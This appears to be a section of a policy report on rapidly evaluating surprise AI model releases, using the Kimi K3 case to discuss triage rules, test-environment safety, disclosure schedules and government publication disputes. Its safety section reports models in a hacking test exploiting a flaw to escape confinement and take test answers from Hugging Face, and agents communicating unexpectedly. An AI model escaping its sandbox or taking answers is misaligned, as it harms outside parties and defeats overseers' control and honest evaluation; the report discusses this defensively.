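The second and fourth triggers follow practices that the Frontier Model Forum describes. The others are new suggestions. K3 met the first and third in cyber, so a single result from the network simulation would have justified more work. Each trigger should lead to a specific test and a date, like the deadlines in CISA's decision tree for software flaws.

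The threshold for further testing should be much lower than the threshold for a public warning. An unnecessary week of tests wastes money and staff time, but an unfounded warning can damage a company and make people less likely to believe the next one.

### Which releases deserve triage?

Evaluators can't run even a one-day check on every new model, so they need a filter they can apply in an hour or two using public information. Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is an obvious candidate. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU assumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

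This filter catches models that are no longer near the frontier, such as GPT-4, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It can also miss capable models trained with less computing power, for instance a small model trained on the outputs of a large one. After a surprise release by an unfamiliar company, outsiders may not even know how much computing power was used. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's own preparedness rules do not depend on legal compute thresholds.

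Benchmark scores are a better filter because they are usually available on the first day. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually skip further assessment for models they expect to score well below the frontier on general tests. The Forum makes an exception for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. OpenAI's assessments also cover minor updates that prove unexpectedly strong, and changes such as publishing a model's weights.

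Combining these ideas gives a workable rule. A release would get triage if at least one of these were true:

- Published scores put it near the best closed model, or above the best downloadable one.
- It improves far more than expected on its predecessor.
- The developer trained it specifically for biology, chemistry or hacking.
- It has a new kind of ability that could remove a bottleneck, such as guiding someone through laboratory work by video.
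- The developer has published the weights of a model that was previously closed.

K3 would have qualified twice, at its launch and again when its weights came out. Developers' scores tend to be optimistic, so relying on them would mostly lead to unnecessary tests. The greater danger is a developer that publishes nothing, so evaluators should include any model whose abilities they cannot estimate from public information.

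If several models qualify in the same week, evaluators can order them by expected reach. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. It also warned that these models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The committee wants to promote American alternatives, which may colour its view of the risks, but use of any privately run model is hard to track. CAISI's download counts for Kimi K2 Thinking came a month after release, too late for triage. On day one, evaluators would have to estimate reach from the price, the licence and the popularity of the developer's previous model.

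Popularity should not be the main criterion, because a few skilled criminals could do a lot of damage with a model that hardly anyone else has heard of.

Any filter will miss something, and evaluators will only find out what it missed if they test some of the models it rejects. Another new suggestion is to run the one-day check on a random tenth of those models. If one turned out to be dangerous, evaluators would know that the filter was too strict. The extra checks would also give the team regular practice.

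### Keeping the tests themselves safe

A rapid evaluation gives an unfamiliar model tools, a hacking task and weaker safeguards than usual. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 showed that this can harm people uninvolved in the test. OpenAI (2026) explains that models taking a test of hacking ability could install software through one restricted connection and found a previously unknown flaw in it. They used the flaw to get out of the test environment and took answers to the test from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes that the models were only trying to solve the task, but the breach still harmed Hugging Face.

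According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already used the same connection software in May to communicate with each other in unexpected ways. In early July, agents had compromised it and caused an outage. Evaluators need a rule that long tasks stop after such an event until somebody can explain what happened, because evaluators working to a deadline will be tempted to restart and look into it later.

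OpenAI also found that the guardrails on its public products would have classified the behaviour as unsafe. The company had disabled them to measure the models' full ability. Evaluators who switch off the filters that block a model can usually leave monitoring on and have it alert a person without interrupting the test.

Before any long agent task, someone outside the testing team should confirm that:

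- the environment has no connection that the task doesn't need, and security staff have tried to get out through those that remain
- it contains no real passwords, keys or personal data
- separate layers of protection would still work if one of them failed
- a person who can stop the test is on duty whenever it is running
- the team knows whom to call if the model reaches somebody else's system.

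Several of these points match measures that OpenAI says it is now strengthening, including confinement, regular security tests and monitoring. Making them a condition for starting long tasks is a new suggestion for rapid evaluations. The checks can run during days one to three, while other staff do the short tests. Another reason to run long tasks later in the week is that a model that only answers questions, with no tools, has far fewer ways to affect the outside world.

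Closed models are harder to isolate completely, because evaluators have to send every request to the developer's service. Evaluators can keep that connection on one machine and run the model's commands on another without internet access. Even then, an inspection can't rule out an unknown flaw, which is what the models exploited at OpenAI. Quick detection and a reliable way to stop the test therefore matter as much as isolation.

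Strict isolation also makes the test less realistic. A real attacker would let the model search the internet and download tools, so the model may score lower in isolation than it would with that access. Evaluators can reduce the gap by putting copies of common tools and documents in the test environment, and should report the restriction next to the score.

If the environment fails its inspection on day four, the team should postpone the long tasks, even under pressure for results. It can continue with question-and-answer tests and report that it has not yet tested whole attacks.

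## Who should receive the findings, and what can they do with them?

Evaluators can't repair or withdraw a model, so their findings reduce harm only if someone else acts on them. The developer of a closed model can still change who uses it and how. Once the weights are public, findings are mainly useful for preparing defences.

### Who can act, and how fast?

The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

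| Recipient | If the model is closed | If the weights are public | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tighten filters, limit access, withdraw the model | Add safeguards to later versions only | Hours to weeks |
| Hosting sites and cloud firms | Stop reselling access | Remove the download page, refuse to run the model | Hours to days |
| Businesses that use the model | Limit the tools and data it can reach | The same | Days |
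| Cyber defenders | Use the model to find and fix flaws | Fix flaws, watch for attacks | Days to months |
| Biosecurity bodies | Help the developer to block dangerous topics | Warn laboratories and DNA suppliers | Days to months |
| Regulators | Demand restrictions | Act against the developer and official copies | Weeks to months |
| Other governments | Run their own tests, warn companies | The same | Days to weeks |

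A government can take a closed model out of public use, as export controls did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the government had lifted the controls by 17 July because Anthropic had added safeguards. In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Neither measure would remove copies of an open-weight model from private machines.

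Hosting sites could make such a model harder to find, and cloud firms could refuse to run it. These steps would mostly stop casual users, since a determined criminal needs only one copy from somewhere else.

Cyber defenders need more detail than a statement that the model is good at hacking, such as which kinds of flaw it exploits, what access it needs at the start and which of its actions would set off an alarm. One useful detail from the Kimi K3 assessment is that K3 began its simulated attack already inside the network, so keeping intruders out would still have been worthwhile.

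Businesses that use the model need other findings, such as whether a malicious email can hijack it. They also need to know that they are using it, which is difficult if a supplier has built it into a product. In November the House Committee on Homeland Security made recommendations on tracking which models are in use and sharing information about threats.

Findings about biology should go to a much smaller group first. Specialists at a national laboratory could check whether the model's advice would work. They could then warn companies that make DNA to order, many of which screen orders for dangerous sequences, without telling the public which step the model had made easier.

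### How long do defenders have to prepare?

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a useful measure of how much time there is to prepare. UK AISI put it at four to seven months for cyber ability.

UK AISI estimated how many months open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests, finding which older closed model each open one matched, and counting the months between their release dates. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

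The measure is coarse. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart, so a small change in an open model's score could move its estimated lag by three months. The range also describes GLM-5.2 better than it describes weaker open models. In The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older, so its lag there was longer.

Most defenders don't get the whole lag, because they may have to wait for the closed model:

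preparation time = lag − wait for access to the closed model

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, most organisations waited about two months for a public version with extra safeguards. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* mentions that version's release. If open-weight models caught up four to seven months after the announcement, those organisations would have had two to five months to use the public version for defence before then. The safeguards may also have blocked some defensive work, since defenders and attackers look for flaws in much the same way.

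Adding AISI's estimate of four to seven months to the jumps of April 2026 gives August to November, though AISI did not mean the estimate as a forecast. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5, in early November. If Mythos 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the estimate was fairly accurate in this one case. But defenders who waited for UK AISI's December comparison of the two models would have had no time left to prepare.

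Other evidence gives a wider range. 박 (2026) reports in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that a DeepSeek model came second overall in an Artificial Analysis cybersecurity ranking in October, which suggests a very small gap on that test. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts Chinese AI three to twelve months behind American AI, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). These estimates cover different abilities, so they don't directly contradict UK AISI's. Defenders would be sensible to plan for four months or less, because being ready late would harm them much more than being ready early.

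An open model that catches up with a closed one can also be far cheaper to use. AISI compared Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that both always solved, and found that Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28.

Clark expects the shrinking gap to change the balance between attack and defence. It could also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response to the July break-in, according to ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). Defenders can run an open-weight model without sending details of their systems to a developer.

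### Four days before the Kimi K3 weights

The joint findings from UK AISI and CAISI came four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing K3's weights, which left enough time to make a decision but not to do much technical work.

Moonshot could have postponed the release and allowed more tests. Governments could have asked it to, and hosting sites could have decided whether to carry the model. Cyber agencies could have sent small companies a short warning with advice on closing unused remote connections and checking backups. But nobody could have repaired thousands of weak networks in that time.

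Moonshot released the weights on time, under a custom licence reported by TechInformed. There is no clear public evidence that the findings led Moonshot, a hosting site or a government to take any protective step in those four days, though some may have acted privately. The joint assessment described what K3 could do but contained no advice for any of them.

In *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*, published on 24 July, Chatham House (2026) complained that Washington and Beijing were arguing over who was ahead and whose models people should use, with too little attention to what the models could do. The US government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, which might have reduced their use by American companies but wouldn't have stopped a criminal elsewhere from downloading K3.

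Huxiu reports that CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major release. For K3, that would have left eight days before the weights came out. But it would have been faster than any government evaluation of 2025 or 2026, and long agent tasks would probably have been unfinished. A report on day three might well have missed K3's one complete solve of The Last Ones, the result defenders most needed. A brief notice after 72 hours, with a promised update before the weights came out, would be more realistic. CNAS also wants CISA to issue alerts and companies to share information about AI threats through a dedicated body. These proposals look easier to achieve than the deadline, and would give evaluators somewhere to send their findings.

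### The dispute over publication

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo, which relayed the report, the officials included the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

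Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) argued that public findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported a role for the National Security Agency but wanted it to work alongside CAISI. His office published the letter on 30 June in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

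CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July, but the timing doesn't show that Budd's letter was the reason. Several other things have come out since:

- NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August.
- On 28 October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, through a partnership with the renamed center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).
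- NIST has also issued guidance on responding to incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

ABC News' November report that the center had stopped publishing its research therefore seems too broad. But the center's published model evaluations since June all appear to concern Chinese models, with American ones included only for comparison. This gives the public a one-sided picture, because a surprise could also come from an American developer.

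### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House's voluntary testing framework is also still unpublished, and Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only a select group of companies would know the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes what the framework should contain, including rules on confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure. Evaluators need to know those rules, which may determine whether a developer can share its findings outside the government.

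Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the government soon sent 132 pages that revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the "trusted partners" that get early access, the legal authority, and the terms for joining a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

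On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found for the narrower request, totalling 60 pages. It did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's list of the records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), includes the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 messages to AI companies about which partners could use a model before its release. For the legal authority, the government pointed to a draft executive order from May.

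The government's reasons for withholding the framework included national security, confidential business information and legal privilege. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these reasons by 6 November, so the attempts to obtain the framework have not yet succeeded.

Publication would help outsiders coordinate with the government, but it might not help much in assessing the next release like Kimi K3. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as covering closed models. In August, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the administration might extend it to open ones. Even then, a foreign developer could ignore the framework because it is voluntary.

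### What should stay secret?

Evaluators have good reason to keep details secret. A working exploit, a laboratory method or a prompt that defeats a filter could help an attacker directly. Publishing private test questions would also spoil them for testing later models. Even a general finding might help criminals identify which of many new models is worth their time.

Publishing the findings openly means other evaluators can find mistakes and more defenders can prepare. Outside results are especially important for Chinese models because their developers rarely publish their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may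 have tested more models privately, but defenders can't use unpublished results to prepare for a release.

Secrecy about procedures is harder to defend. ARI's September letter, backed by a coalition that Semafor described as coming from both left and right, warned that a lack of accountability could damage public trust. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, accepted that the government might need to classify the benchmark, but he told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." This distinction seems right, because people can judge whether a process is fair and complete without seeing the test questions.

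For K3, publishing the main result was clearly sensible. Criminals could already pay to use the model and try an attack themselves, while many defenders had no other way to learn that the model, which anyone would soon be able to download, had completed a whole simulated attack. The case for publishing could be weaker for a closed model available to only a few companies, because a detailed account of its abilities might encourage someone to steal it.

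### Disclosure in stages

Evaluators can publish only part of what they find. The schedule below is a new suggestion that adapts coordinated disclosure from software security to surprise releases.

| Time after confirming a serious finding | Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | Developer and the responsible government agency | Evidence, test conditions, urgent advice |
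| Within 3 days | Hosting companies, affected software makers, operators of essential services | The details they need to protect themselves |
| Within 7 days | The public | Main finding, number of attempts, limits, advice |
| After a fix or a safety review | Other researchers | Methods and transcripts, without dangerous instructions |

Evaluators should share their findings sooner if the weights are about to be released, while someone can still delay the release. They might give the developer of a closed model up to a week to repair a filter, but holding back findings about an open-weight model makes sense only if defenders are using the time.

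Telling the developer first can also backfire. An unfriendly company might close the evaluators' accounts or train its filter to recognise the test. Evaluators should save their evidence and finish the most important runs before contacting the developer. They should also keep the private stages short, because every additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

Some details should never reach the last stage. If a model gives useful instructions for making a biological weapon, other researchers can check the finding under secure conditions.

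### When a preliminary result becomes a political argument

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, used the K3 assessment to argue that the panic over Kimi should stop. He wrote on X that American frontier models were still ahead and that unreleased models made the lead even larger, and he praised the president's light approach to regulation. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reported the post on 25 July and added that Sacks was supporting Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had cited the same assessment.

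Sacks was right about the ranking, which both tests supported. But a model can trail the leaders and still be dangerous. The same assessment had concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks, and the existence of more capable American models does little to protect those companies. The assessment also provided no evidence about whether light regulation was working.

The institutes made this reading easier by opening their summary with a description of K3 as significantly below the leading models and mentioning its complete solve of the simulated network only near the end. Someone who wanted a ban on Chinese models could just as easily have distorted the results in the opposite direction, by quoting the complete solve and leaving out the other nine attempts and the absence of defenders.

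Evaluators can't control how politicians use a result, but they can state in one sentence how the model ranks, what dangerous things it can do and what they haven't tested. For K3, they might have written, "K3 is weaker than the leading models but can attack poorly defended networks by itself; we have not tested biology." A politician could still quote half of that sentence, but anyone who read the original would see what had been left out.

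An expiry date on preliminary findings would also help, because people will treat them as final if evaluators never replace them. Evaluators could promise to publish a new result within 30 days or, failing that, a note explaining which questions are still open.
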